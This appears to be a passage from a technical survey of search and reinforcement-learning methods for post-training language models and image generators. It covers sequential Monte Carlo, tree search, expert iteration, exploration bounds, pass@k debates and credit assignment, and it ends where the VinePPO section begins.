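Value-guided decoding intervenes at every token. It applies the optimal next-token rule with a network's estimate in place of the exact soft value. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the exponentiated estimate a twist function, ψ, and sample each token from

q(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) ψ(s′)

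where s′ is the text s with token a appended. The ideal twist is exp(V_β(s′)/β). One network pass can output a twist for every token in the vocabulary, just as a language model outputs every probability at once. The extra cost is therefore about one network evaluation per token.

The twists have to be learned. FUDGE has the reference model complete many partial texts, and trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired property. Zhao and colleagues instead raise the twist on beginnings of good samples and lower it on beginnings that the current twists already favour. Any remaining errors multiply across tokens. If they make each token of a 100-token answer 5% too likely, the whole answer is about 130 times too likely.

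### Sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo corrects for such errors by running K partial texts side by side. At each step it extends every text by one token drawn from some distribution q, and gives it the weight

w = [ π_ref(a | s) / q(a | s) ] · ψ(s′)/ψ(s)

It then draws K texts from the current set in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, which tends to duplicate promising texts and drop poor ones. At the last token, exp(r/β) replaces the twist. Copying a partial text is a reset to that state, which is trivial when the state is just the text.

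In the earlier two-token example, the reference model starts half the texts with 1. Exact twists give these texts 4.19 times the weight of the others, so about 81% of the texts start with 1 after the first resampling. After the second resampling, about 71% of the texts are 11, as in the tilted distribution.

The method generates K answers' worth of tokens and evaluates a twist for each token. As K grows, its output approaches the tilted distribution even if the twists are poor, because the final weights use the real reward. Poor twists do require a larger K. With constant twists and q = π_ref, the method is equivalent to sampling K whole answers and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This takes as much compute as best-of-K and is just as likely to miss a one-in-a-million answer.

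### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to an earlier point and try something else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for reasoning in which each action adds a sentence or paragraph to a partial solution. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average result of the branch so far, N counts visits, and c sets how much the search favours branches it has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new step, estimates its value, and updates the averages on the path back to the root. The estimate can come from a value network or from writing the solution to the end and scoring it.

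Suppose an answer has 20 steps of 50 tokens each, and the search runs 64 simulations before each step. If a value network scores each new step, the search generates 64,000 tokens, the length of 64 full answers. If every simulation runs to the end of the answer, it generates 672,000 tokens. A separate reward model adds computation and the delay of sending text between machines.

Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) reduced these delays by building the reward estimate into the language model, in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*. Their algorithm grows a balanced tree of short continuations, 10 tokens each by default, and follows the best branch. Its answers won 79.7% of comparisons against greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The researchers estimate that a tree with four branches per node and 64 leaves slows generation only threefold, because the branches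 run in parallel. The model still generates roughly 64 times as many tokens.

Theory helps less here than the deterministic transitions might suggest. Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, give efficient planning algorithms for known deterministic dynamics, but they assume that rewards arrive at every step and that later ones count for less. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 50 steps contributes at most about 0.5% of the maximum total, so a planner can rule out weak branches early. A planner can't bound the value of a half-written proof this way, because the only score comes at the end and may still be 0 or 1.

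AlphaZero's search works so well partly because board games are easier to search than text. Go has at most 361 points to play on and chess usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model has about 100,000 tokens to choose from and can form a practically unlimited number of sentences. Every finished game also has an exact result, whereas the reward for a text may be a learned estimate. AlphaZero trained its value network on millions of games played under the same rules, but a value network for text must evaluate half-finished answers to unrelated questions. Formal mathematics at least has exact outcomes, because a proof checker verifies whether a proof is valid, and DeepMind's AlphaProof uses tree search there.

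### Expert iteration

AlphaZero also stores the results of its search in its network. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the share of simulations that each move received, and its value estimates towards the results of the games. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves. This loop of searching, imitating the search and searching again is called expert iteration. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes language-model versions in which tree search produces reasoning for the model to train on. Filtered supervised fine-tuning, where a model trains on its own correct answers, is expert iteration without the tree search.

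In principle the gains compound quickly. If a network learns to reproduce the results of best-of-16 exactly, the best of 16 answers from that network is as good as the best of 256 from the original model. After five such rounds, a single answer is as good as the best of about a million. KL-penalised training also compounds. If each round uses the previous round's optimum as its reference model, k rounds give the original model's tilted distribution for β/k. But each round can store only what its search finds. If only one answer in a million earns any reward, 16 samples will almost never include it. Progress then depends on adding partial rewards, or on training with easier prompts in a way that also improves answers to the hard one.

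DeepSeek tried expert iteration with tree search while developing R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, and listed it among the project's unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers divided solutions into steps, used a value model to guide the search, and trained both the policy and the value model on the results. They attributed the failure to the enormous search space and the difficulty of training a good value model. Limiting the number of continuations made the search feasible, but the search could then get stuck in a local optimum. R1's main training instead used GRPO on whole answers.

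Tree-search training has since produced better results. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Searching on every problem took too much computation, so they concentrated on problems the model solved less than about 25% of the time, and saved correct solutions for reuse. When a search found no correct answer, they trained against the wrong answer the model was most confident in. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, and the method used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than simply training for longer.

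*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary tree search counts visits to each branch separately, so it treats two wordings of the same idea as two unexplored options. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting where every poor strategy has m wordings, the reward lost to exploring those strategies eventually grows m times as large.

Their remedy is a small output layer trained to predict random labels of +1 and −1, which are redrawn each time a state comes up. After n visits to a state, the best prediction is the average of its n labels, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. The layer therefore acts as a visit counter, and similar wordings share a count because the language model represents them similarly.

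The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that trains without a tree. In the last row, the test-time search also uses the learned counts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, no search | Qwen2.5-7B, with search | Qwen3-4B, no search | Qwen3-4B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.6 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary tree search | 22.3 | 27.8 | 53.3 | 62.1 |
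| Tree search with learned counts | 24.3 | 32.8 | 54.0 | 66.5 |

Without search at test time, ordinary tree-search training beats DAPO by only about one point, and learned counts raise that lead to between two and three points. Searching again at test time adds another 8.5 points for one model and 12.5 for the other, so training stored only part of the benefit of search. But some of the test-time gain may come from voting, because the search has no access to the correct answer and instead rewards each solution for agreeing with the current majority.

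### Imitating search or training on rewards

The simplest form of expert iteration imitates good solutions without regard to how good each one is. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that this wastes information. They compare two learners. The first imitates n correct solutions from an expert, such as a search procedure or a stronger model. The second sees n of the base model's own attempts and the reward for each. An attempt can use up to H tokens. Each token has a reward of 0 until the attempt reaches a correct solution and 1 after that, so faster solutions get a higher total reward.

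If correct solutions vary a lot in length and style, the imitator has to copy this variation without knowing which parts help. In the worst case, its reward falls short of the expert's by an amount proportional to H/√n. With rewards, the shortfall is at most proportional to H/n, provided the base model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its own average. For H = n = 10,000, these expressions equal 100 and 1. Setlur and colleagues point out that the imitator's problem remains even though the transitions are known and trivial. The comparison assumes that an expert solution and a reward label cost the same, which is often untrue.

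On an artificial task with a small model, imitation fell further behind the expert as the token limit grew, while reward-based training stayed close up to a point. For the MATH benchmark, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to imitate search transcripts, which they built by joining several wrong attempts to a correct one. Best-of-N with a trained verifier was about eight times as efficient as this imitation in test-time tokens and six times as efficient in training data. Imitation did better on problems whose solutions were all similar.

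These results favour using a verifier over imitating search transcripts. They provide less evidence on whether to use the verifier for search or for fine-tuning, because the MATH comparison omitted reinforcement learning, which required too much compute.

### Searching over the starting noise

A one-step image generator turns starting noise z directly into an image G(z), with no partial outputs to compare, so the search has to be over z. Reweighting the distribution of z by exp(r(G(z))/β) makes the images follow the tilted distribution exactly.

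Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, search this space without differentiating the generator or the reward. Their method, ZeNO, tries 16 small random changes ε_i to the current noise, generates an image from each and computes its reward r_i. It then updates the noise to

√(1 − b) z + √b ε + η · average of (r_i − r̄) ε_i

where r̄ is the mean reward, ε is fresh noise, b = 0.01, and η sets the step size. The last term moves z towards changes that scored above average. The first two keep it close to the kind of noise the generator expects. Repeating this 200 times takes 3,200 images. The method adapts Kappen's path integral control, but uses linear weights because exponential ones gave poor estimates from so few samples.

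In a two-dimensional test, ZeNO's output had a KL divergence of 0.003 from the tilted distribution, compared with 0.25 for gradient-based updates. With the image generator SDXL-Turbo, ZeNO raised the score for drawing the right number of objects from 51% to 96%, against 93% for best-of-N with the same number of images. For placing objects correctly, however, ZeNO reached 68%, below best-of-N's 90%. ZeNO moves in small steps from one starting point, so a bad start is hard to escape. In these image experiments, it kept the best image it found, which favours high rewards more strongly than the tilted distribution does.

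*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) presents LeNO, which stores this search in a network that predicts a correction to the starting noise. GRPO trains the network on groups of corrections to the same noise, while the generator stays frozen. The table shows results for SDXL-Turbo with three rewards that predict human preferences.

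| Method | Network evaluations per image | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-N | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

With 1/400 of the evaluations, LeNO gets between a third and three quarters of the gain from best-of-N, depending on the reward. LeNO combined with a small search beats both large searches. AlphaZero combines stored and fresh search in the same way, since the trained program still searches before every move.

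### Cost, generalisation and the tilted distribution

Search repeats the same amount of computation for every new output, while fine-tuning requires a lot of computation at the start and then adds little or none per output. The number of outputs at which the two totals are equal is the training computation divided by the computation saved per output. For proteins, where each reward requires other programs to design and fold sequences, training the fine-tuning method LeNO used about 36,000 reward evaluations. The search method ZeNO used 480 for every protein, so LeNO needed fewer in total after 75 proteins. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for a laboratory that needs a thousand proteins, but not for one that needs ten. LeNO also produced slightly more usable structures, 31% against 28% with a medium-sized generator.

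Search with an exact checker does not depend on whether a new prompt resembles the training prompts. But it needs a reward at generation time, and unsolved questions have no answer key. For these, the search must rely on voting or a learned verifier, which may itself fail on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning needs the checker only during training, but the improvement has to carry over to new prompts. LeNO provides some evidence that it does. Trained on four preference and image-matching rewards, it raised another generator's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.70 without training on that test.

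| Method | Cost of one answer | What it approaches with enough computation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N answers and N rewards | The highest reward the reference model can reach |
| Value-guided decoding | One answer and a value estimate per token | The tilted distribution, if the values are exact |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | K answers and their value estimates | The tilted distribution |
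| Tree search | Often dozens of answers or more | The highest reward within the tree |
| KL-penalised fine-tuning | One answer, after training | The tilted distribution, if training reaches the optimum |

A fine-tuned model can score well on the fine-tuning objective and still be far from the tilted distribution. Suppose the tilted distribution divides its probability equally between two kinds of proof, and the tuned model writes only one kind, with the correct relative probabilities among proofs of that kind. The KL divergence from the tuned model to the tilted distribution is log 2, so at β = 0.1 the objective is only 0.07 below its maximum. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the tuned model never writes the second kind.

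Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to estimate both divergences, and the estimates can reveal this kind of loss in a model trained with PPO. The second estimate needs samples from the tilted distribution, which are easy to get when the reference model often produces good answers but take a lot of computation when it almost never does.

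## Exploration when there is no environment to discover

Exploration can mean learning the dynamics, learning the reward, or finding outputs that score well. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn the dynamics, because it doesn't know what is behind a door until it opens it. Researchers also say a language model explores when it writes varied answers in training, although its dynamics are already known. It may still need data to learn an unknown reward, and computation to find good outputs, which may be rare.

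Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study exploration when the agent doesn't know the transitions. The agent receives no reward and must find a set of policies that together reach every state about as often as any policy could. It sees only detailed observations, such as camera images, from which it must work out a few underlying states. Resets make the computation easier because the agent can learn functions of single observations instead of the functions of pairs it would otherwise need. The trainer of a language model can skip this exploration, because entering a text puts the model in the corresponding state.

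### Learning an unknown reward

If the reward depends on what people prefer, the trainer has to learn it from human comparisons and wants to use as few as possible. Online DPO is a simple way to collect them. The current model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, the trainer reruns DPO on all the comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration, because the model writes anything new only by chance. They prove that it can fail even with two possible answers. If the reference model almost never writes the better answer, nearly every pair contains the worse answer twice, and comparing the two provides no information. The number of rounds needed can exceed ½exp(1/(8β)), which is about 134,000 at β = 0.01, even though a person who saw both answers once or twice would know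 which to prefer.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Training minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ_i | x_i) + DPO loss

where the ỹ_i are answers that the reference model wrote and α sets the strength of the bonus. The new term lowers the probability of answers that the reference model already produces, which leaves more probability for others. For each comparison, XPO pairs an answer from the current model with one from the reference model.

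The bonus is a form of optimism, a standard idea in reinforcement learning. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that fits its data. If the hypothesis is right, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the agent learns something. The link to the bonus is the identity behind DPO. At the exact optimum,

V_β(x) = r(x, y) − β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

for every single answer y. A policy that gives the reference model's answers a low probability therefore corresponds to a high soft value for the prompt, which means that better answers must exist somewhere.

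Xie and colleagues point out that this identity holds for each answer separately only if the transitions are deterministic. The learner doesn't need to know the transitions, and the guarantee for XPO also covers deterministic problems with unknown dynamics. The saving in data therefore comes from the transitions being deterministic, not from the learner knowing them.

In preliminary experiments, XPO matched passive variants of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a larger reduction. They trained a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and used that estimate to choose informative comparisons. With Google's Gemma models, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same performance as ordinary training on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

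In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combine existing comparisons with new ones. They prove that the existing comparisons reduce the number of new labels needed, even when training on those comparisons alone would give a poor model.

### One correct answer among a million

When the reward is a program, the trainer may have nothing to learn about the environment but still face a hard search. Suppose a task has one correct answer, which is 20 tokens long. At each step, the reference model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two tokens, whether or not the preceding tokens are correct. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other.

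The reference model writes the correct answer with probability 2⁻²⁰, so blind sampling takes about a million tries on average, or 21 million tokens.

Now suppose a checker can also tell whether an unfinished answer is still correct. The algorithm draws a token, checks it, and draws again from the same place if the token is wrong. Each position takes two draws on average, so the whole answer takes about 40 draws.

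This method uses both the checker and resets. Without resets, the algorithm can still use the checker to abandon an answer at the first mistake, but it must then start again from the prompt. Getting 20 correct tokens in a row is like tossing 20 heads in a row, which takes about 2.1 million tosses on average.

With resets but no checker, the algorithm can return to the first ten tokens of an earlier answer but has no way to check whether they were correct. The best it can do is try the possible answers systematically, reusing shared beginnings to save tokens. It still has to score about 524,000 complete answers on average, and each extra token in the answer doubles that number.

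| Tokens generated, on average | No resets | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | 21 million | 1 million |
| Every prefix can be checked | 2.1 million | 40 |

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar contrast for a simplified language model where only the last layer learns. If the reference model already has a reasonable chance of answering correctly, a variant of the policy gradient needs close to the minimum number of reward queries. If the reference model does no better than random tokens, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking the answer after every token removes this exponential growth.

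The check has to be fairly accurate. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves exponential lower bounds for samplers that can draw next tokens from any prefix. Some of these bounds hold even when the sampler also has an approximate reward model for unfinished answers.

### Coverage and the lower bound on computation

The 20-token example has no structure for an algorithm to exploit. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi study problems that do. They count the rewards the algorithm collects separately from the samples it draws from a model, and use the number of samples as a proxy for running time. In their setting, the algorithm may query an answer's reward only after a model has produced that answer. A weak sampling oracle draws answers from the reference model, and a strong one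 draws them from any tuned version of it.

Their structure is the linear-softmax assumption. A fixed function φ describes each prompt and answer by d numbers, called features, and the tuned models have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( θ·φ(x, y)/β )

where θ is a list of d weights. This is the tilted distribution for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. It resembles training only the last layer of a network, whereas developers usually train many more layers, so the results are a guide to real fine-tuning and not a description of it.

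The coverage coefficient measures how far the optimum is from the reference model:

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A large coefficient C means poor coverage. C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the reference model before a good one turns up by chance. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the formula for the tilted distribution implies that C is at most exp(R_max/β).

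For example, suppose a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1, and β = 0.1. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, C is about 100. If it is right one time in a million, C is only about 21,500, because the penalty is so strong that even the optimal model is right only 2.2% of the time. For the same reference model at β = 0.05, the optimal model is right 99.8% of the time, and C is close to a million.

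Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

min{ C, exp(R_max/β) }

unless the algorithm collects rewards for a large share of all possible answers. Their formal theorem sets R_max to 1 and has exp(1/(2β)) in place of exp(1/β), which is a good deal weaker at moderate β. It also needs many features, about 1/β³ of them.

The proof constructs a problem in which one good answer corresponds to an unknown direction θ* in the feature space. A tuned model produces that answer with reasonable probability only if its θ points in almost exactly the same direction. To find the answer, the algorithm can either search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or draw about C answers from the reference model. The strong oracle doesn't help, because the right tuned model to request depends on the unknown θ*.

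This bound applies to algorithms that get all their answers by sampling from the reference model or its tuned versions, not to algorithms that are also given correct solutions from a textbook or a stronger model.

### SpannerSampling

Under the linear-softmax assumption, the number of rewards that XPO needs grows only with the square of the number of features, no matter how poor the coverage is. Online DPO may need about C rewards. But XPO's bonus makes its loss non-convex, so gradient descent may get stuck, and Xie and colleagues left open whether a computationally efficient method can minimise it.

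Foster and colleagues study algorithms that collect rewards only on answers drawn from linear-softmax models. They show that no such algorithm can both need little data and run in polynomial time, if a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic problems is true. This holds even if the running time may grow in proportion to exp(1/β). In their construction, finding a tuned model that produces informative answers is as hard as finding an assignment of true and false that nearly satisfies a large logical formula.

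SpannerSampling avoids this problem by using more computation during sampling. It first draws many pairs of answers from the reference model. It collects rewards for a pair only if the difference between the two answers' features points in a direction that the pairs already scored do not cover well. Once the scored pairs span the directions that matter, almost every new pair is redundant, so the algorithm can process millions of answers while collecting a limited number of rewards.

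In the next phase, the algorithm fits the weights θ to the rewards by least squares, sets the predicted reward advantage to zero wherever the features are still uncertain, and samples from the resulting tilted distribution. To sample, it draws answers from the reference model alone until it keeps one, keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β). It then collects the real reward of that answer and repeats these steps.

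The number of samples SpannerSampling needs is proportional to C times a polynomial in the other quantities, so it matches the lower bound in the factor that can be exponentially large. The final model also needs about C reference samples per answer. SpannerSampling therefore learns the reward efficiently but does not store the result of its search in a network's weights.

### Resets and token-level coverage

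The sampling oracles described so far return whole answers. Foster and colleagues also consider an algorithm that can choose any prefix and sample the next token after it. For this algorithm, they replace C with a token-level coefficient, the largest ratio between the optimal and the reference probability of a single next token. In the 20-token example with a small β, the optimal model always writes the correct token, so the token-level coefficient is 2, while C is about a million.

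Their multi-turn algorithm works backwards from the last token, fitting a next-token policy for each position. Its running time depends on the token-level coefficient, even though only whole answers receive rewards. This is consistent with the 20-token example, where resets without a checker achieved little, because the algorithm also assumes that the optimal next-token policy is linear-softmax in the given features at every prefix. With few features, the 20-token example can satisfy this assumption only if the features already distinguish correct prefixes from incorrect ones, which amounts to having the checker.

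| Algorithm | Rewards to collect | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | About C in bad cases | Two samples per round |
| XPO | Polynomial in the number of features | Not polynomial, if the conjecture is true |
| SpannerSampling | Polynomial in the number of features | C times a polynomial |
| Multi-turn version with resets | Polynomial in the number of features and the length | Polynomial in the token-level coefficient |

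The reference model's probabilities can also guide exploration. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) describes a hidden path along which the model gives each correct token a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, but once a wrong token takes it off the path, it gives every token the same probability.

If a path is 100 tokens long, with two tokens to choose from at each step and a probability of 0.6 for the correct one, the whole path appears once in about 10²² samples. An algorithm with resets can draw the next token 381 times from the same prefix, keep the more frequent one, and move on. It finds the path with a probability of at least 95% after about 38,000 draws. Rege builds this into a KL-penalised training problem with a reward only at the end, and shows that resets reduce the number of model queries from exponential in the path length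 to nearly proportional to it.

Rege proves that, without resets, an algorithm that sees the full next-token probabilities along each sampled answer still faces the exponential barrier, because it can reach the informative prefixes only by luck. Standard PPO and GRPO sample without resets.

The exponential gap is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who can read the probabilities would find this hidden path by greedy decoding in 100 steps. Rege's second construction is harder because the most probable token is the same everywhere and carries no information, so the algorithm has to look at the less probable ones. In both constructions, the reference model's probabilities contain information that can guide the search. They contain none when both tokens have a probability of 1/2 everywhere, as in the 20-token example.

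### Does fine-tuning only sharpen the reference model?

These results suggest that reward fine-tuning should work well on problems the reference model sometimes solves and badly on the rest. Some researchers go further and argue that it only sharpens the reference model, making good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They compared pretrained Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had tuned with GRPO and similar methods. With one attempt per problem, the tuned models did better on every mathematics benchmark. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark,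 the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version at k = 128.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved seven problems that it rarely got right. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely.

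Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger model's answers, did expand the range of problems the student could solve. This fits the theory, because the stronger model supplies answers that the student would almost never have sampled.

Sharpening alone can't explain why the tuned models fell behind. With a checker as the reward, the tilted distribution makes a correct answer more likely on every prompt that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A model at the exact optimum would therefore have a higher pass@k at every k. The tuned models must have become less likely to answer some problems correctly, either because training stopped short of the optimum or because what they learned in training generalized poorly to the test problems.

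A small example shows how this produces the crossover. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts it falls from almost 100% to 50%. When training rarely samples a success on the harder problem, little prevents the success rate on that problem from falling to zero.

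Pass@k results also depend on how large k is. A language model gives some probability to nearly every text, so strictly speaking, fine-tuning never adds an answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually solve any problem, but their argument relies on their pretrained models having succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. If fine-tuning raised the success rate on a problem from one in a billion to 50%, that would be a new ability for all practical purposes.

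Such increases can come from making each step more reliable. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Training on the long proof alone would make no progress, because in practice no attempt would earn a reward.

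This is the argument for a curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones. In the 20-token example, the trainer might set tasks that end after 5, 10, 15 and then 20 tokens, each with its own checker. If the model keeps what it has learned, each stage takes about 32 tries, or about 128 in total. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues, arguing that such training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

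Another approach is to seek out answers that differ from those already tried. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) does this using the model's internal representations. In most of the model and task combinations it tested, this method found correct answers with fewer checks than random sampling.

### Compact states

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, attribute the ceiling to the choice of state. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts are always different states, even if they leave the same problem to solve. A chess program can use the board position as its state and ignore the order of the moves that led there.

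They illustrate the point with a combination lock that needs ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from two options. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They trained two small networks by Q-learning. The network that received the current position as its input solved the lock within 30,000 steps. The other received only the list of past actions and had not solved it after 800,000 steps.

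The lock is easy for the position-based network, which has only ten inputs to learn about. The position also reveals whether the last action was right, since a wrong one leads back to the start. The prefix checker in the 20-token example provides much the same information.

Yuan and Xie then trained language models on Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), and Futoshiki (filling a number grid with inequality signs between cells). One version of the model received the starting board and its past moves, and the other received only the current board. Both learned the format from examples and were then trained with GRPO, with a reward only for solving the puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles Qwen3-4B solved before and after GRPO.

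| Input to the model | Measure | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past moves | One attempt, after | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Past moves | 128 attempts, before | 98 | 22 | 5 |
| Past moves | 128 attempts, after | 97 | 4 | 7 |
| Current board | One attempt, after | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Current board | 128 attempts, before | 100 | 28 | 11 |
| Current board | 128 attempts, after | 98 | 81 | 85 |

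With past moves as input, the model solved fewer Sokoban puzzles in 128 attempts after training than before, as Yue and colleagues also found. But with the board as input, training raised the share of puzzles solved in 128 attempts from 28% to 81% on Sokoban and from 11% to 85% on Futoshiki.

The starting board and the moves determine the current board, so the models had the same information in principle, but one had to work out the current board. A third version, given the current board and all the past boards and moves, solved 57% of the Sokoban puzzles and 44% of the Futoshiki puzzles in one attempt. Providing the current board therefore accounts for much of the gain, and dropping the history adds to it.

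To find out why, Yuan and Xie repeated the training with the exact advantage of every move, which removes most of the difficulty of working out which moves were good. On Futoshiki, the model given past moves reached 54.8% and the model given the board reached 64.8%, a gap of 10 points compared with 75 in the original training. The two experiments also differ in how training began, but the comparison suggests that much of the failure on Futoshiki came from the sparse reward. Results from a smaller model more strongly support the idea that the input itself matters. On an easier version of Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B scored 94.2% with the board and 0.2% without it, even with exact advantages.

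The experiments also put the history-based models at a disadvantage that ordinary reasoning models don't have. Yuan and Xie required every model to output its next move without written reasoning, because a model that reasons in words tends to describe the future boards. A reasoning model can therefore write a compact state into its own text, but it can't easily discard the rest of its context.

Compact states add structure that the worst case in Foster and colleagues' lower bound lacks, although Yuan and Xie present them as a way around the bound. If a puzzle has a manageable number of positions, an algorithm can combine what it learns from all the move sequences that lead to the same position. This saving comes from the rules of the puzzle, which are a second set of dynamics. The known dynamics of text don't provide it, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Yuan and Xie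 used the true rules during training, but at test time a separate network predicted each new board, which reintroduces the errors of a learned dynamics model. In their theory, the resulting loss grows with the cube of the number of moves.

### What a new proof shows about fine-tuning

The strongest claims about sharpening date from 2025 and concern fairly small models. Researchers can test larger models on open mathematical problems, which have no published solution to reproduce.

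A language model's proof of a new theorem refutes one reading of the sharpening claim, that language models can only reproduce solutions people have already found. Yue and colleagues make a narrower claim about what fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model. The proof alone doesn't separate the contribution of fine-tuning from those of pretraining, search, software tools and human guidance. Isolating it would require testing the pretrained model with the same tools, guidance and computation.

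A proof checker also makes long proofs easier to find, because it can test each lemma separately and the author can keep the ones that pass, as the algorithm in the 20-token example keeps correct tokens. The check gives less guidance than in that example, since a correct lemma may be useless for proving the theorem.

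## Credit assignment when any state can be revisited

Credit assignment means working out which actions in an episode raised or lowered its reward. A language model's trainer can measure this by restarting any half-finished answer as often as needed, whereas a robot's trainer can't replay an episode from the middle to find out which movement went wrong. The difficulty for language models is how much computation the measurement takes.

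### Measuring the credit of a step

To estimate the value of a prefix, the trainer generates several continuations from it with the current model and averages their rewards. It then does the same after one more step of the answer, and the difference between the two averages estimates the advantage of that step. Because the transitions are deterministic, the difference doesn't include randomness from the environment, as it would in the shop example, where demand varies randomly from day to day.

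Suppose a model takes four steps to reach a wrong answer. Sampling many continuations from each prefix gives the success rates below. Under even credit, every step gets the final reward, 0, minus the success rate from the prompt.

| Prefix | Chance of success | Measured credit of the latest step | Even credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | | |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |
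| After step 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After step 4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The mistake is in step 3. The measured credits add up to −0.5, so they divide the shortfall among the steps, while even credit assigns the whole shortfall to every step. In this answer, even credit makes a helpful first step less likely. Han and Hu showed that such errors cancel over many answers, so measured credit helps by reducing noise.

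The measurement is also noisy. With nine continuations per prefix, the credit of step 3 has a standard error of about 0.19, so −0.5 is clearly distinguishable from zero. The credit of step 1 has a standard error of about 0.23, more than twice its true value of +0.1, so it can't be reliably distinguished from zero.

It also requires generating many tokens. For a 400-token answer with 100 tokens per step, generating nine continuations from each of the first four prefixes takes 9,000 tokens. The number of prefixes and the length of the continuations both grow with the answer, so the total grows with the square of its length. A 40-step answer of 4,000 tokens would require 738,000 tokens, about 185 times its length.

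*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, also cautions that feeding a partly written answer back into a model may not exactly reproduce the results the model stored for those tokens while writing them. It therefore recommends repeating the measurement from the same prefix to see how much the answer varies by itself.

### VinePPO

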